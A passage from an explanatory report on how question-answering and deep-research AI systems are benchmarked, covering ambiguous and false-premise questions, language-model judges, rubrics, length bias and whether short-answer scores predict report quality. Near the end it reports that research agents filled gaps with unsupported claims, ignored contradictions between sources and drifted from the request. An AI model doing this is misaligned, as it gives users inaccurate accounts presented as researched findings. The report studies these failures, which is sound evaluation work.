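The score is the share of those short answers that appear in a system's reply, so a system that always finds only one reading of each question and answers it correctly gets 50%. The best system, Park and colleagues' own, scored 38.7%, and plain retrieval with the same model scored 25.1%. Two graduate students with web access scored 73.0% on a sample of 60. On average the systems gave less than one accepted answer per question, so missing the second reading doesn't fully explain their low scores. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would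 probably do better.

In the first stage of this process, the four models unanimously flagged 11,703 of 24,834 MuSiQue questions for one type of ambiguity alone, an over-specific condition such as "highest mountain in Europe". Models told to look for ambiguity may find too much of it, and the two readings of a question often lead to the same answer. When they lead to different answers, scoring against MuSiQue's answer key counts a valid answer as wrong.

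A question can also assume something untrue. Unlike a null query, such a question has no answer in any corpus. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 of them. One is about which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where the archer Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, where no Iranian won that event. One of the answer options is Hassan Yazdani, an Iranian who won gold there at 74 kg.

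The models saw no documents and chose among three plausible answers and "I do not know", which was the only correct choice. Random guessing would score 25%. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%.

Shafiei and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "I do not know". Each of the three cited false information in the question only about a quarter of the time. That figure appears to be a share of the "I do not know" answers, in which case Claude spotted the false premise in roughly 11% of all the questions. The task is harder than it needs to be because no answer option says that the question is mistaken. A system with a search tool would have a better chance, since it could look up the 2016 results.

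### Why benchmark makers prefer short answers

A program can grade a short answer at almost no cost and will give it the same grade every time. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues restricted FanOutQA to factual questions with a single answer. They point out that planning a trip also involves gathering facts from many places, but judging the plan is a matter of taste.

Comparing strings fails on longer answers. When Xiang and colleagues told ChatGPT-5 to reason step by step, the grading model still scored its answers at about 4.5 for accuracy, but their word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.247 to 0.192 because they were worded differently.

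A research report has no single correct version, as the survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes, so most benchmarks for reports rely on language models as judges. Their agreement with people gets worse as the outputs get longer:

| What the model judged | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to FRAMES questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% |
| AuthTrace answers, marked 0 to 3 | GPT-4o mini | 90% |
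| Which of two reports is better, no guidance | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% and 44% |
| Which of two reports is better, with a rubric | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% and 57% |

The last two rows come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with experts on two sets of research reports. These figures are not on the same scale as the others, because choosing between two reports is a different task from marking an answer right or wrong. A guess would be right about half the time, or less where the experts called a tie. Even so, a judge that agrees with experts on 57% of pairs is close to useless for separating two similar systems.

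A rubric is a list of points that a good answer should cover, often with weights. It helped DeepSeek on both sets of reports but did not help every judge on every kind of text. Checking individual points is also error-prone. In *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025), a model with 235 billion parameters reached an F1 of only 0.69 when judging whether long answers met rubric points.

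In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 101 research tasks, longer reports also tended to score higher because they covered more of the points listed in the rubrics. Some of this advantage is real, since a longer report may hold more information. But Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800, and many readers would prefer the shorter one if it answered their question.

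Human experts are better judges than models, but they also disagree with one another. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, plain model judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.63 on average, while human scores correlated with one another at 0.81. Some of the disagreement between models and people therefore comes from disagreement among people.

Giving partial credit for separate claims is a workable compromise. When Ming and colleagues had people mark 240 AuthTrace answers, they found that GPT-4o mini's grades were about two points too generous on average but ranked the three systems in the same order. Grading claim by claim still doesn't test whether an account is coherent, such as whether it gives the right weight to each source or contradicts itself between sections.

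### Do short-answer scores predict report writing?

Developers often treat short-answer search as practice for research. According to *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained to write reports, most open research agents are still trained and tested only on short outputs. No published study seems to have compared a range of systems' scores on short-answer multi-hop questions with their scores on report writing to see whether the two agree.

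Short-answer questions and report writing both need good searches, so skill at one might be expected to help with the other. *RubricEM* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on report-style questions alone raised a model's average on four short-answer benchmarks, including 2WikiMultihopQA, from 67.8 to 73.5. This is evidence that the tasks share some skills, probably in searching. But because the model was trained on report-style questions and tested on short answers, the result does not show that a model trained or chosen for short answers will write good reports.

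Other failures occur only in the longer task. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors they found in samples of agents' working records. Agents asked to find a fact stopped too early, relied on search snippets or overlooked evidence they had already retrieved. Agents asked to write a report ignored contradictions between sources, filled gaps with unsupported claims and drifted from the original request. A system that answers in one word has almost no opportunity to make the last two mistakes.

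The tests by Ming and colleagues provide limited evidence of how well rankings on one benchmark predict rankings on another. LightRAG, the runner-up on all three Wikipedia benchmarks, scored 14.5 on the AuthTrace questions that need four or more documents, below the 16.2 that the same reader scored with no documents. Across the seven systems that retrieve text, the rank correlation between those AuthTrace questions and each Wikipedia benchmark is only about 0.3. Without LightRAG, which accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, the correlation is between 0.71 and 0.83. Seven systems are too few for either figure to be reliable. AuthTrace also differs from the Wikipedia benchmarks in language and subject, and its answers are much shorter than reports.

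A proper test could compare how systems rank on expert-graded research reports with their scores on MuSiQue, and it would not be very expensive. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to grade 640 reports, or roughly $3.50 each. At that rate, grading 100 reports from each of 12 systems would cost about $4,200.
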